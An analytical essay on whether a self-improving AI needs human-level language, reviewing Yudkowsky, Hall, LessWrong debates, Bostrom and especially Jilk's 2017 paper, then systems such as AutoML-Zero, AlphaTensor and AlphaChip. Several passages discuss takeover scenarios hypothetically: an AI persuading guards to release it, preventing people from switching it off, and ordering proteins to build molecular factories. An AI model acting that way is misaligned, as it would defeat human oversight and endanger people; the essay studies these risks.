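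He also described how he might be wrong. He suggested that mice would do little better than chance at modifying mice. Similarly, perhaps no affordable AI can improve itself much until it does computer science about as well as people, and until then its programmers must do the work. In that case, if human-level computer science requires reading papers and understanding what a colleague wants a program to do, even the first recursive step would require a good deal of language. The minimal-conditions argument therefore makes the start reading doubtful but doesn't refute it.

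Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, reported the computer scientist Lou Steinberg's explanation of why programs that write programs had made so little progress. A description of a program that is much simpler than its code makes sense only to someone who knows a lot about the world. For example, "Stop the lift if anyone is in danger" is a short instruction, but a programmer has to know what can hurt people in lifts to carry it out. A self-improving program could avoid this difficulty when its target is a number, such as running time, but it's harder to see how it could when the target is to become better at research.

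Hall's main question was whether there is a level of ability from which a program can improve itself without limit. He called such a level "universality", after the universal computer, which can run any program given enough time and memory. Experience gave reason to doubt that such a level exists. Chimpanzees learn, but they will never build an artificial chimpanzee however long they try, and every learning program so far had eventually stopped improving. There was also a theoretical objection that a learner must favour some patterns over others, and the more strongly it does so, the faster it learns but the narrower the range of things it can learn.

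In favour of unlimited self-improvement, Hall cited Ray Solomonoff's mathematical method of prediction, which can find any regularity in any string of symbols. No computer can carry it out exactly, but Hall saw no barrier to better and better approximations. He relied most on the example of science. A single scientist may be trapped by a bad assumption, but the scientific community eventually replaces its theories, and Hall saw no upper bound on what it could learn. He concluded that unlimited self-improvement was possible, but only with a community of AIs at the level of research scientists.

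That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A few centuries of growth cannot show that growth has no limit, and scientists' brains did not improve during that time, so science is another of Yudkowsky's weakly self-improving processes. Hall doesn't make language a condition of universality, but scientists work together by writing and reading, and his first example of how fast a future AI might learn was that it could read a book in one second. Yudkowsky had suggested in 2002 that AIs might instead pass thoughts, memories and skills to one another directly. Such AIs could communicate with one another without English, but they would still have to read existing science or redo the research. Hall's analysis refutes none of the three readings, and his requirement of a community gives some support to the view that language is needed to sustain improvement.

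Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor, which ran in Chicago in 1942, to illustrate the difference between a process that fades and one that sustains itself. The difference depends on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. If k is below 1, a chain started by one neutron ends after an average of 1/(1 − k) neutrons, including the first. In the reactor k was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. But about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of other atoms. Without them k would have been 0.9946, and each chain would have ended after about 185 neutrons on average.

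Yudkowsky did not offer this as an argument by analogy, and its numbers are not evidence about AI. Still, suppose k is the average number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. Language could contribute less than 1% of those further improvements and still determine whether the process stops after 185 steps or goes on. Showing that an AI can start improving itself without language, or even get a long way, would therefore not settle whether it can continue.

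The failure of every program so far also doesn't settle whether a later one will succeed. Yudkowsky appealed to Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of something that has not yet happened. After n failures, the rule gives the next attempt a 1/(n + 2) chance of success, and the chance that at least one of the next m attempts succeeds is m/(n + m + 1). If 50 programs had failed, for example, the next would have about a 2% chance of success, and the chance of at least one success in the next 50 would be about 50%. The rule treats all attempts as alike, so it is only a starting point for someone who knows nothing else about them.

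### The 2011 exchange: language as a milestone

In a 2011 discussion of criticisms of the intelligence explosion on the web forum LessWrong, participants argued about what would show that general AI was getting closer. One proposed milestones that included automatic bug-fixing, chatbots that win Turing tests, a simulation of a simple worm, and answering questions put in ordinary language, which IBM's quiz-playing program Watson had recently done well. This participant thought a general AI would need something like language because it would have to deal with other agents. They granted that language was not strictly necessary for AI to appear, but still counted it as weak evidence.

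Another participant replied that a seed AI could threaten humanity's survival without ever processing language, for example by engineering nanotechnology (machines built at the scale of molecules). The participant also argued that the lack of good language processing was poor evidence that AI was far off, because a seed AI might start without it and add it after a few rounds of improvement. The two participants soon agreed, and a small calculation shows how they could.

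Suppose someone gives general AI a 10% chance of arriving within a decade, and thinks machines would already handle language well in 60% of the cases where it is that close and in 30% of the cases where it isn't. Good language processing then raises their estimate to about 18%, and its absence lowers it to about 6%, so either one is only weak evidence. Its absence would lower the estimate to zero only if good language processing always came at least a decade before general AI. The possibility of a seed AI that learns language late is a reason to doubt that it always does.

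The suggestion that a seed AI could add language later is an objection to the start reading, that self-improvement cannot begin without human-level language. The objection succeeds if a seed AI without language is possible, which the participant assumed. The participant conceded, or at least did not dispute, the sustain reading, that self-improvement cannot continue without such language, since the AI in the example does acquire it. The participant also guessed that this would take only a "few rounds" of self-improvement. If it took hundreds, the AI might stall before acquiring language.

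The nanotechnology example is an objection to the risk claim, but the participant only asserted it. A machine that could engineer at the molecular scale would need to know a great deal of chemistry, and the participant didn't explain how it would learn this without reading. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper has a fuller version of the story, in which an AI emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, then uses the proteins to build molecular factories. Placing an order takes far less than an adult's command of language, but it requires some dealing with people. The AI in that story has also improved itself enormously by then, so it could probably have learned to talk. The example depends on a machine that is brilliant at chemistry but remains poor at language, and nobody in the exchange argued that this combination was likely.

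### The 2014 exchange: deleting the modules

*Will AGI surprise the world?*, a 2014 LessWrong post, discussed how experts and governments would react as AI advanced. In the comments, one participant wrote that a general AI would be an alien mind and might understand human language only late in its development. Another agreed that an early general AI could lack language, but thought that by definition it must be good at the kinds of thinking people are good at. The reply was that a general AI need not start out good at any particular task, as long as it can become good at it given suitable data and computing power.

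The participant who gave this reply had a design with no language processing. Its makers would give it goals in a special language, something between a simplified Lojban (an artificial language based on logic) and a programming language. To show that such designs were reasonable, the participant proposed a thought experiment that starts with a diagram of a complete human-level AI, with a box for every specialised module. Each module is removed if the others could rebuild it, given the necessary data and computing power. Otherwise it is replaced with the weakest version that would let the system rebuild the rest. The result, once nothing more can be removed, is a seed AI. The participant's own attempt removed language processing, among other parts, and left about a dozen general methods of learning from data, a structure to connect them, and an internal language for representing anything.

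This is a useful way to think about design, because a finished mind can do much more than it must be able to do at the start. A human baby, for example, can't speak. But the thought experiment doesn't show that language is dispensable. That depends on whether the other modules could rebuild language, which is the point in dispute, and the experimenter only imagines the result. The supporting evidence is one participant's judgement about a hypothetical machine. The participant had studied the best language systems of the time and saw nothing in them that a less capable seed AI could not rediscover.

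The result also depends on how much data and computing power count as "necessary". Without a limit on computing power, almost every module can be removed, since natural selection began with none of them and produced people. Some of the data that a module needs may be in books. If the rest of the system can rebuild its skill at AI research only by studying what researchers have written, it has to rebuild language first.

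The order of deletion matters too. Suppose the reasoning module and the language module could each rebuild the other. Deleting language first leaves a seed that reasons without language, while deleting reasoning first leaves a seed that has language and learns to reason. The participant recognised that the method was a local search, which may find different answers from different starting points, and recommended several attempts. Even if every judgement is correct, the experiment shows only that a seed without language is one possibility. That would defeat the start reading but not the sustain reading, because the seed rebuilds its missing modules, including language, before it goes beyond the human-level design in the diagram.

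The participant who had defended human-like abilities also argued that commercial demand should make narrow applications much better before anyone builds a full general AI. Nothing above refutes this argument, and it supports the weak reading that language tends to arrive first.

### Persuasion among Bostrom's strategic abilities

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) treats improving an AI and influencing people as separate abilities. He lists six abilities that would give a machine strategic power: amplifying its own intelligence, planning strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economic productivity. Social manipulation includes persuasion, which a machine could use to win human helpers or to talk its guards into releasing it from an isolated computer. Bostrom thought that a machine with a superhuman ability to amplify its own intelligence could use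 that ability to acquire the other five.

If he is right about that order, a machine could begin to improve itself while it was still bad at persuasion, which counts against the start reading. But a list of separate abilities doesn't show that a machine can have one without the others. Skill at designing minds might also give a machine much of what it needs to understand and persuade people. The sustain reading also remains possible, because Bostrom's machine may learn language on the way to superintelligence.

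A machine might do great damage through hacking and technological research, two of the abilities on Bostrom's list, without persuading anyone. Defenders of the risk claim therefore have to explain why those abilities would fail in a machine that understood people poorly, while critics have to explain how the machine would get hardware, money and materials, and keep people from switching it off, without the help of persuasion. If the machine can acquire persuasion by improving itself, as in Bostrom's order, a tester who finds it a clumsy talker may learn very little about how it will talk after the next round of improvements.

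## 2017: the argument that an intelligence explosion requires language

Jilk (2017), in *Conceptual-Linguistic Superintelligence*, argued that an AI can sustain an uncontrolled intelligence explosion only if it can form concepts and use words much as people do. Without these abilities, he argued, it could neither learn enough to build its successors nor keep people from stopping it. He therefore disagreed with Bostrom, who thought that a machine could improve itself first and become persuasive later.

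David Jilk founded eCortex, an early deep-learning company, and later wrote an epic poem about the first human-level AI, according to Futurati Podcast's *The story of the first AGI*. His paper appeared in *Superintelligence*, a 2017 special issue of the Slovenian computing journal Informatica. In it, he defends the sustain reading of the improvement claim, asking what keeps an intelligence explosion going and saying little about what starts it.

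Jilk says his argument does not cover a superintelligence that people might build directly, without any chain of self-improving machines. He also sets aside autonomous weapons, automated decisions that nobody can explain, and every other danger from AI that does not come from an intelligence explosion. So even if every step in his paper is right, it does not show that existential risk from AI requires human-level language. He also assumes that outside conditions favour an explosion, with enough resources and no insurmountable technical barrier, so that he can focus on what the machines themselves must be able to do.

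### The argument step by step

Jilk compares an intelligence explosion to a nuclear bomb, whose designers had two main problems. Enough neutrons had to split further atoms, and the reaction had to go far enough before its own energy blew the material apart. In the same way, he says, each AI in the chain must be able to produce the next one, and it must be able to stop anyone from breaking the chain. The "next one" may be a new system or an improved version of the same system. His argument then runs as follows:

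1. In an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, each system must aim to build a more intelligent successor and be able to do so without human help.
2. Building a successor takes a large share of what people know about computing and the physical world.
3. A system can get this knowledge by learning it from people or by discovering it again.
4. To learn it from people, a system needs a conceptual-linguistic faculty.
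5. Discovering it again would take too long for the process to count as an explosion.
6. So a system without the faculty cannot keep the explosion going.
7. Each system must also be able to prevent people, or earlier systems in the chain, from stopping the process.
8. To do this, it must predict what people will do at least as well as other people can.
9. Predicting people that well takes concepts like theirs, and so it takes the faculty.
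10. So a system without the faculty cannot protect the explosion.

The first six steps are the knowledge argument, and the other four are the resistance argument. Either argument, if sound, would be enough to establish the conclusion, because an uncontrolled explosion needs both abilities, so a critic must find a fault in each. Someone who gives each argument a 40% chance of being sound, and treats them as independent, should give the conclusion at least a 64% chance, since the chance that both fail is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. But the arguments are not fully independent, because both rely on the same idea of what makes an explosion "uncontrolled", and a fault in that idea would weaken both.

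### Words joined to experience

In Jilk's account, the conceptual-linguistic faculty combines two kinds of mental representation, words and "semantic contents." Words are discrete, so a word is either "bank" or some other word. Semantic contents are what remains of past experience with things, and they blend into one another. A concept is a word joined to some semantic contents, and the connection works in both directions. Seeing a bank brings the word to mind, and the word brings back some of what banks look like and do, even when no bank is nearby.

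Jilk illustrates this with a walk down a city street. The walker sees a building, which weakly calls up the word "building" and more strongly the word "bank". That word leads to "mortgage" and "money", and perhaps to a mental picture of banknotes. The walker may then reason in words that the next mortgage payment needs a transfer, or may imagine logging in to make one. On a day when the walker had other things on his mind, the same building would have started a different train of thought. Jilk thinks people can invent tools and predict events because they can both imagine what would happen in the world and handle words as bare symbols when they reason logically.

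In his view, no AI had this faculty in 2017. Cyc linked words only to other words, not to the world. Programmers could add a face detector to such a system, but that would give it one fixed category where people have many overlapping ones. Deep neural networks had learned rich, graded representations of sights and sounds, but their labels were poor substitutes for words, because one label did not call up another and a network in use went only from picture to label.

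The machine need not copy the brain and may do most of its thinking quite differently. Jilk allows that the faculty could be a single module in a very alien mind, provided the module stays active throughout. He asks for "substantial functional similarity" to the human faculty and admits the phrase is somewhat vague.

The faculty Jilk describes is therefore not the same as human-level language. A machine might learn physics from textbooks, slowly but well, and still converse badly. It might also converse well without having the faculty, because Jilk thinks semantic contents develop through perception and movement. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that language models trained only on text can solve common-sense problems in many fields, which raises the question of whether their words refer to anything. Jilk's paper does not establish that a language test can show whether his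 condition holds.

### The knowledge argument

Jilk writes that human knowledge outside people's heads lies mainly in words, diagrams, and objects such as tools and machines. Nobody can use the words and diagrams without the concepts behind them. Objects are also hard to interpret, because it is rarely clear from a tool alone what it is for. An AI that found a soldering iron would need a demonstration or a manual. If it took a computer chip apart to learn how people had made it, it would have great difficulty unless it could reconstruct the designers' ideas.

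Could someone translate human knowledge into another form, so that a machine without the faculty could use it? Jilk answers with a thought experiment. Suppose an AI has all the equations of known physics and a thorough explanation of them. Many of the equations contain the speed of light, so the AI has to know what light is:

- Its teachers can give examples, such as the sun, lightning, fire and reflections, but the AI must generalise from these to kinds of light it has never met.
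- It must recognise the instruments that people use to produce light and measure its speed, and pick out their parts in spite of noise and variation.
- It must be able to imagine an instrument at work in order to use it.
- It must interpret texts of very uneven precision and tell physics from poetry about light.

A programmer could type in the speed of light as 299,792,458 metres per second. Jilk replies that such "hardcoding" only moves the difficulty to other notions. Here, the AI would have to know what a metre is.

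The example makes a good case that a machine can't apply physics to the world unless it can connect the symbols to things. It is less convincing about language. A machine could learn to detect light and time its journey between two mirrors without having words for them. Jilk accepts the general point, saying explicitly that he is not claiming a machine needs the language faculty to understand and act in the world. Words matter here only because people wrote their physics down in words. The knowledge argument therefore shows a need to read, but how great that need is depends on how hard it would be to learn the same things another way.

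Jilk thinks a machine without language would have an enormous amount to work out for itself. People took about 100,000 years to get from modern mental abilities to the verge of building AI. He expects a machine to be faster, but it would have to learn how objects move, make tools, find and refine minerals, and eventually manufacture transistors, all without knowing in advance that it needed these things. People who can read can learn that a thing is possible before they try to make it. He argues that simulated worlds would not help much, because they leave out most of reality's complexity and what a machine learns in them tends not to work in the real world.

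The figure of 100,000 years probably exaggerates the delay, since people found most of the relevant science in the last four centuries. A machine that worked a hundred times as fast as the scientists of that period would need only four years to repeat their work. But faster thinking doesn't speed up physical processes such as growing crystals or digging mines. Jilk's conclusion that rediscovery would be far too slow seems reasonable for a machine that has to make its own chips from raw materials.

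Jilk allows one exception, in which the structure of reality permits some "prodigious shortcut" that an AI with just the right design could find. He knows of no evidence for such a shortcut, and finding one would take extraordinary luck. An AI that found one might build its successors fairly quickly even without the faculty. But it would not have learned most of what people know about the world, and Jilk thinks people could exploit those gaps to shut it down.

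This concession is brief but important. If a shortcut is possible, the knowledge argument shows only that a machine would have to be very lucky to manage without language, not that it must have language. Jilk's claim of strict necessity then depends on the resistance argument alone.

### Knowledge that comes as code, data or proofs

Much of the knowledge in AI research, unlike that in mining and metalwork, is already in a form that machines can use. A computer can run source code without understanding its purpose. Given the code that trains a neural network, a data set and a measure of accuracy, a system could change the code, run it and keep whatever raises the score. It would benefit from decades of research without reading any of the papers. Mathematicians have also written some proofs in a formal notation that a program can check line by line, and a machine could build on those theorems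 in the same way.

Machines can use these notations today without first learning natural language, just as a pocket calculator can multiply without any record of how people first explained multiplication. This would still be true if a defender of Jilk replied that the notations grew out of natural language, as *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* points out.

A better reply is that a person chose the score in the training example, and the code doesn't record why accuracy on those particular pictures mattered, what the researchers tried and abandoned, or what they would have measured if they could. A column of numbers could be doses, prices or temperatures. The machine can raise a given score without this information. But once that score stops being a good guide to intelligence, the machine has to find a better one, and it would then need information about what the first score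 was supposed to represent. Jilk can add that software that acts in the world needs a good representation of it, so a machine that improves such software has to understand more than code.

So the objection works for the parts of AI research that run entirely on a computer and have a clear measure of success, and Jilk's position looks stronger for the rest. Premise 4 is too broad, because a system without the faculty can use some human knowledge, perhaps a lot. How far that would take it depends on how far improvement in software alone can go.

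### Improvement in software alone

Jilk considers a system that increases its intelligence indefinitely by changing only its software, inside a purely computational environment. It would not need to learn about the outside world. He sees no need to worry about such a system because it would have no side effects in the world and could not get more computing power than people had given it.

Jilk next supposes that the system has access to the internet. He calls it an "extravagant assumption" that a system without the faculty could make sense of the internet, but he grants it for the sake of argument. The system might then take over all the internet's available computing power, with side effects that could be "incidentally devastating but not existentially threatening". To go further, it would have to gain people's cooperation or manipulate them, and it could do neither without the faculty.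 He concludes that software-only improvement would be constrained and would not sustain itself.

A limit on computing power does not by itself prevent an explosion. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out a common model in which A is the efficiency with which AI systems turn computing power into research labour, and C is the amount of computing power:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

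Here δ is research productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, and is lower when researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. The exponent β is higher when new ideas get harder to find more quickly. Even if C stays constant, growth speeds up whenever λ is greater than β. For instance, if λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, A has an exponent of 1.3, and each doubling of efficiency takes about 19% less time than the last. If β is 1 instead, the exponent falls to 0.8 and each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last.

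Jilk could reply in two ways. First, the model treats all research labour as AI labour, and Ord presents it as describing AI that already does research as well as a human. On Jilk's account such an AI has the faculty, so the model doesn't cover systems without it. Second, thinking may not be able to replace experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that a software-only explosion is possible only if research labour can readily substitute for computing power. If it can't, Jilk is right that the process would be constrained, but a machine with perfect command of language would run into the same limit.

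Jilk's point about side effects is weaker. The owners of an isolated system paid for it because they want to use what it produces. They will read its results, copy its methods into other products and eventually connect it to something, which would end its isolation without any effort by the machine. In the internet case, his only support for the view that devastation on that scale must stop short of an existential catastrophe is the claim that people would be able to intervene.

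### People who want to help

Jilk excludes human help because people could end the process by withholding it. But people might not want to withhold it. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes companies that warn about self-improving AI while they work to build it. Self-improvement with human help may already be speeding up AI development. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that Anthropic recently made two years' worth of progress in one year, and that AI help with code accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. METR called the estimate very uncertain, and Anthropic, which had commissioned the work, withheld the most useful evidence from publication.

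Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people, AI agents, automated tests and computers can carry out recursive improvement together, so it doesn't require one AI to rewrite itself. People could read the literature and decide what to try while the machines searched for better algorithms. The process would need human-level language, but people could supply it, and none of the machines would need Jilk's faculty.

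Jilk can answer this objection with his definitions. A process that people can end by stopping work is not uncontrolled, and if it still produces a superintelligence, that may count as one that people built directly. But his claim then leaves out what companies are doing now. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues found in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (2026) that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

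He could also give an answer that doesn't depend on definitions. If people helped for ten years and then withdrew in alarm, the latest machine would have to continue without them. If it still couldn't use human knowledge by itself, the process would stop. Human help would only have delayed the point when the machine needs that ability.

This answer works if people do withdraw their help. But a company that fears its rivals may keep helping despite its own alarm, without any machine persuading it to. Ord expects recursive self-improvement to widen the gap between a leading AI system and one a few months behind it, so a company that stopped alone would fall further behind. The process may then be uncontrolled in the ordinary sense, because nobody can halt it even though each person involved could stop work tomorrow.

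### The resistance argument

Jilk argues that to protect the explosion, a machine has to anticipate how people might try to stop it. It must understand their motives and plans, and predict what they will do, individually and in groups, at least as well as other people would. It must also know how people see its weaknesses. All of this depends on human concepts, so a machine without similar concepts would badly misunderstand its opponents.

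The AI might try to rely on statistics, recording what people do and extrapolating. Jilk replies that people can deceive such a system. He gives the example of the Allies in the Second World War, who had broken Germany's Enigma code and took care not to reveal it. An observer who knew only the pattern of Allied actions would have drawn the wrong conclusion, as the Allies intended. Jilk says people are good at finding and exploiting rigid behaviour, and would do so with the AI.

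There was already some evidence that machines could cope with deception. In the same issue of Informatica, the editor-in-chief, Matjaž Gams, reported that AI had beaten the best human players at two-player poker, a game of bluffing and hidden cards. The program did not need to discuss anything with its opponents. Jilk could fairly answer that poker has fixed rules, and that a machine that has learned every possible move in a game is unprepared for a move outside it, such as an opponent cutting off its electricity.

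The step from prediction to language is also open to question. A machine might learn from cameras and network traffic that people who gather around a certain cabinet tend to switch things off, and it might act on this without understanding a word they say. That could be enough for simple threats. But people make more elaborate plans in meetings and messages, and the first visible sign of such a plan may be the loss of power, so a machine that could not follow the discussion might learn of it too late. This gives Jilk a good reason to require language as well as concepts, though the machine would only have to understand language, not speak.

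A more serious difficulty is that the explosion requires only that people do not stop it, not that the machine can prevent them from doing so. Bacteria have become resistant to antibiotics without any understanding of doctors. A process could survive because it is fast, widespread or unnoticed. Ord warns that recursive self-improvement could advance capabilities faster than society's ability to understand and respond, and that bigger jumps between released models would leave no chance to learn from the harms of moderately powerful systems. Outsiders may also see little of what is happening. Sarma and colleagues note that there is no systematic reporting on how much research AI companies have automated, or on how much of their models' improvement comes from AI-generated ideas.

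Jilk's best answer is that bacteria are a poor model because they are everywhere and need nothing that people can easily take away. An intelligence explosion would need large data centres, which are easy to find and use a lot of electricity. It would also take time. Ord's analysis supports this by showing that growth can approach a vertical line only if the time between one improved system and the next shrinks towards zero. If training each new system takes three months, people have a chance to intervene every three months.

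But having many chances helps people only if they know they need them. Suppose that staff have a one in five chance of recognising the danger in each round, independently of the other rounds. The chance that they miss it for five rounds is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and for ten rounds it falls to about 11%. With these figures, a machine that understands nothing about people could well get through a short explosion, but probably not a long one. Premise 7 is therefore false as a strict requirement. A weaker version is plausible: the longer an explosion lasts and the more harm it visibly does, the more likely it is to need some active defence against people.

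Jilk also thinks that the faculty would give machines a reason to hesitate before building successors. A system with the faculty would form a concept of itself. Since no system can prove in general that an altered version will keep its purposes, it would face a danger from its successors much like the one people face from AI. It would have to consider which of its values mattered most, and might decide not to build a successor. Jilk does not claim that this guarantees a good outcome for people.

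### Acquiring the faculty on the way

Jilk argues that every system in an uncontrolled intelligence explosion must have language, but a series of systems becomes uncontrolled only when it can continue without people. His premises therefore allow for a seed AI that starts without language and learns it later.

Jilk answers that a system with a new conceptual-linguistic faculty would begin with no concepts and would have to acquire them through dealings with the world and with people. People could assess it while it was learning, before it could defend itself thoroughly. Human children take many years to acquire concepts, and Jilk assumes that a machine would take long enough for people to notice.

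But a machine has to learn language only once, because its developers, or the machine itself, can copy the result into any number of successors. And since Jilk allows the language faculty to be a module, a self-improving system might not have to learn language at all if its makers could connect it to a module that already had. Today's language models could serve as that module only if they meet his grounding requirement. If they do, the learning is already done, and a system without language might gain it quickly.

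### The faculty as a warning sign

Jilk infers that progress towards the faculty would be a "harbinger" of superintelligence, meaning AI that can sustain an explosion and that people probably can't control. He argues that there can be no uncontrolled explosion as long as no machine has the faculty. He expects it to develop gradually, but thinks that the learning period would give people time to act even if it didn't. The one exception he mentions is a machine that gets its concepts from a copy of a human mind, and he is confident that people would foresee that.

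The arrival of the faculty is harder to interpret than its absence, because Jilk says the faculty is far from sufficient for an intelligence explosion. A system would also need a drive to create successors, and perhaps a way to handle physical objects. If another requirement, such as the capacity proposed in *Self-Reference in Large Language Models*, is still missing when the faculty arrives, the explosion might be decades away. Jilk's abstract calls the faculty an indicator of "imminent superintelligence", which is stronger than his argument supports. Later in the paper, he more accurately describes it as one important step on the way.

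To find out whether a system has the faculty, he proposes these questions:

- Can it learn to associate words with semantic contents?
- Does a suitable stimulus, such as the sight of a bank, activate the right contents and words?
- Does a word activate the right contents when the system remembers it or receives it from someone else?
- Are these activations graded and overlapping, and do they depend on context?
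- Does activating one word or its contents also activate related ones?
- Can the system take in human language and then use it flexibly in actions that affect the physical world?

Only the last question is wholly about behaviour. Answering the others properly requires looking inside the system. Jilk intends this because he distrusts the Turing test by itself. Engineers can build a program that passes it without having the ability the test is supposed to reveal. He would combine tests of behaviour, which show that a system *seems* to have the faculty, with an examination of whether its mechanism could support it.

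A false pass was not an urgent concern in 2017, when Gams wrote in his editorial that the Turing test was still "mission impossible" for even the most advanced systems. A false fail is also more dangerous if the test serves as a warning sign. If a machine has the faculty but fails, perhaps because its makers never trained it to imitate a person, people relax when they should not, whereas a program that passes without the faculty leads them to take unnecessary precautions. Inspecting the mechanism helps with both mistakes, but companies may not give outsiders the access they need, and investigators must recognise semantic contents that the machine may store in an unfamiliar way.

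Jilk also suggests working backwards from his two requirements by asking whether a system can use human knowledge to build its successors, and whether it understands people well enough to foresee how they might interfere. He concedes that using these tests to prove his main claim would be nearly circular, but he thinks they would be useful in practice. They are arguably better than his other questions because they test for the dangerous abilities directly. The first test would detect a system that could build better successors but gave no sign of having the faculty, which someone watching only for language would miss.

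## 2016 to 2026: programs that improve AI methods without language

Jilk expected software that improved itself inside a computer to run into limits, mainly a shortage of computing power. Between 2016 and 2026, researchers built programs that searched for better learning algorithms, faster code and better chip layouts without using natural language. These programs are the most direct possible counterexamples to the improvement claim, because each worked on something AI systems depend on.

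These programs all repeat a short cycle. The program proposes a variant, such as a changed line of code or a new position for a component, and a computer scores it by running or simulating it. The program then keeps the variant if it scored well, or adjusts a neural network so that later proposals resemble the successful ones. Eurisko worked roughly this way in the early 1980s. The cycle doesn't require words, as long as someone has decided what to vary and how to score it.

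A program can run this cycle for a long time without becoming any better at improving itself. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, started with only the rules of Go and became far stronger than any human player by playing against itself. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes how its successor, AlphaZero, learns. A neural network suggests moves, a search looks ahead from them, and training makes the network more likely to suggest the moves that the search preferred. The improved network then guides the next search, which finds better moves for the network to learn from.

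This feedback loop improves only the program's play. DeepMind's programmers wrote the search procedure and the rule by which the network learns, and both stay the same however many games the program plays. A counterexample to the improvement claim would have to be a program whose output makes the next round of search more capable.

### Evolving a learning algorithm from arithmetic

In neural architecture search, which attracted wide interest after 2016, a program varies a neural network's layers and the connections between them, trains each version and scores its accuracy. Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) objected in *AutoML-Zero* that experts had already done most of the design by supplying sophisticated layers as building blocks. With these layers, advanced search methods often did only slightly better than choosing at random.

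Their own program started with much less. Each candidate was a short piece of code in three parts, which set up the memory, made a prediction and learned from each example. It could use 65 operations at the level of school mathematics, but no calculus and no ready-made machine-learning methods. The first candidates were empty. The program scored candidates on how accurately they told apart two kinds of object in tiny pictures. At each step it picked a few candidates at random, copied the best with a random change, and deleted the oldest in the population.

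Useful code is rare in such a large space. Even for fitting straight-line relationships, only about one random candidate in ten million beat a standard method. The search succeeded because one processor core could score thousands of candidates a second and because later candidates could build on small improvements. On practice problems generated by random neural networks, the search reinvented backpropagation, the standard way to train a network. Its best algorithm correctly classified 84.06% of pictures that had not been used in the search, compared with 82.22% for a simple two-layer network that the researchers tuned with the same amount of computing.

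That is an impressive rediscovery, but a two-layer network was a weak baseline by 2020. The search could never have found convolution, which the best image-recognition systems relied on, because the three-part format could not express it. People also chose the tasks, the operations and the format. When an evolved algorithm contained a line that suited only its practice tasks, the researchers had to find and fix that line by hand.

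The output did not help the next round of search either, because the evolved algorithms classified pictures and did not propose new algorithms. Real and colleagues mention early programs meant to improve themselves, including Lenat's, and say that their own work dropped this requirement. In two years, comparable architecture search experiments went from needing hundreds of graphics processors to needing one, but this was because people had designed better spaces to search.

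### Faster multiplication and sorting

DeepMind later adapted AlphaZero to games in which winning means finding a working algorithm. In *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) introduced AlphaTensor, which searches for ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) in fewer steps. Neural networks constantly multiply matrices, so a faster method could speed up AI in general.

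Multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices usually takes eight multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it in seven, and applying his method twice multiplies 4 × 4 matrices in 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. In AlphaTensor's game, each move adds one multiplication to the algorithm and loses the player one point, and the game ends when the algorithm is correct. AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices in 47 multiplications. That is only 4% fewer than 49, but a programmer can treat a large matrix as a 4 × 4 grid of smaller ones and repeat the method at each level. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has six levels, so AlphaTensor's method needs 22% fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

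The 47-step method works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, which ordinary neural networks don't use. For ordinary numbers, AlphaTensor cut one case from 80 multiplications to 76, among other gains. It also found methods that ran faster than Strassen's on particular processors, though a method tuned for one processor did less well on another. People turned the problem into a game, chose which coefficients an algorithm could contain and built the network around the problem's symmetries. They also gave it five million solved examples, which are easy to make by starting from an answer and working back to the problem.

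AlphaDev, which Mankowitz and colleagues built in a similar way, writes sorting programs by adding one processor instruction at a time. Its score depends on whether the program sorts correctly and how fast it runs. Its program for sorting three items took 17 instructions, where the best human program took 18, and its program for five took 42 instead of 46, but it found no shorter program for four. Engineers translated the results into the programming language C++ and got them accepted into a widely used standard library. The new code was up to 70% faster for lists of five items, and about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000.

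In principle, AlphaTensor could speed up its own training by discovering faster ways to multiply matrices. But a search that runs 5% faster finds the same things in slightly less time, and the next gain is usually harder to find. If the first round made the search 5% faster and each later round gained half as much as the one before, even an endless series of rounds would make it only about 10% faster than at the start.

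A search sometimes finds an answer that cannot be improved. Mankowitz and colleagues checked roughly 10³² programs to prove that no program shorter than 17 instructions can sort three items, so even a machine with perfect English could not find a shorter one. Once a search has found the best answer to its problem, someone has to give it another problem, and in both projects people did.

### The dispute over chip layout

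A program could also improve AI by designing better chips for it. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) described a Google system, later named AlphaChip, that places a chip's large blocks on a grid one at a time. After placing the last block, it receives a score based on rough measures of wire length, component crowding and wiring congestion. The paper claimed that the layouts matched or beat those of human experts, and that the system got faster and better as it trained on more chips.

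Google researchers published the AlphaChip method in Nature in 2021, and *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that chips across Alphabet now use its layouts. If those chips help train later versions of AlphaChip, then AlphaChip has contributed to its own improvement. How much it has contributed depends on whether its layouts are better than the ones other methods would have produced, which is disputed.

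*An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) compared the system with human experts and with simulated annealing, an old method that makes random changes to a layout and, as it runs, becomes less likely to keep those that make it worse. Goldie and colleagues objected that their critics had skipped the system's training on earlier chips, used far too little computing power, stopped the training early and tested it on outdated designs.

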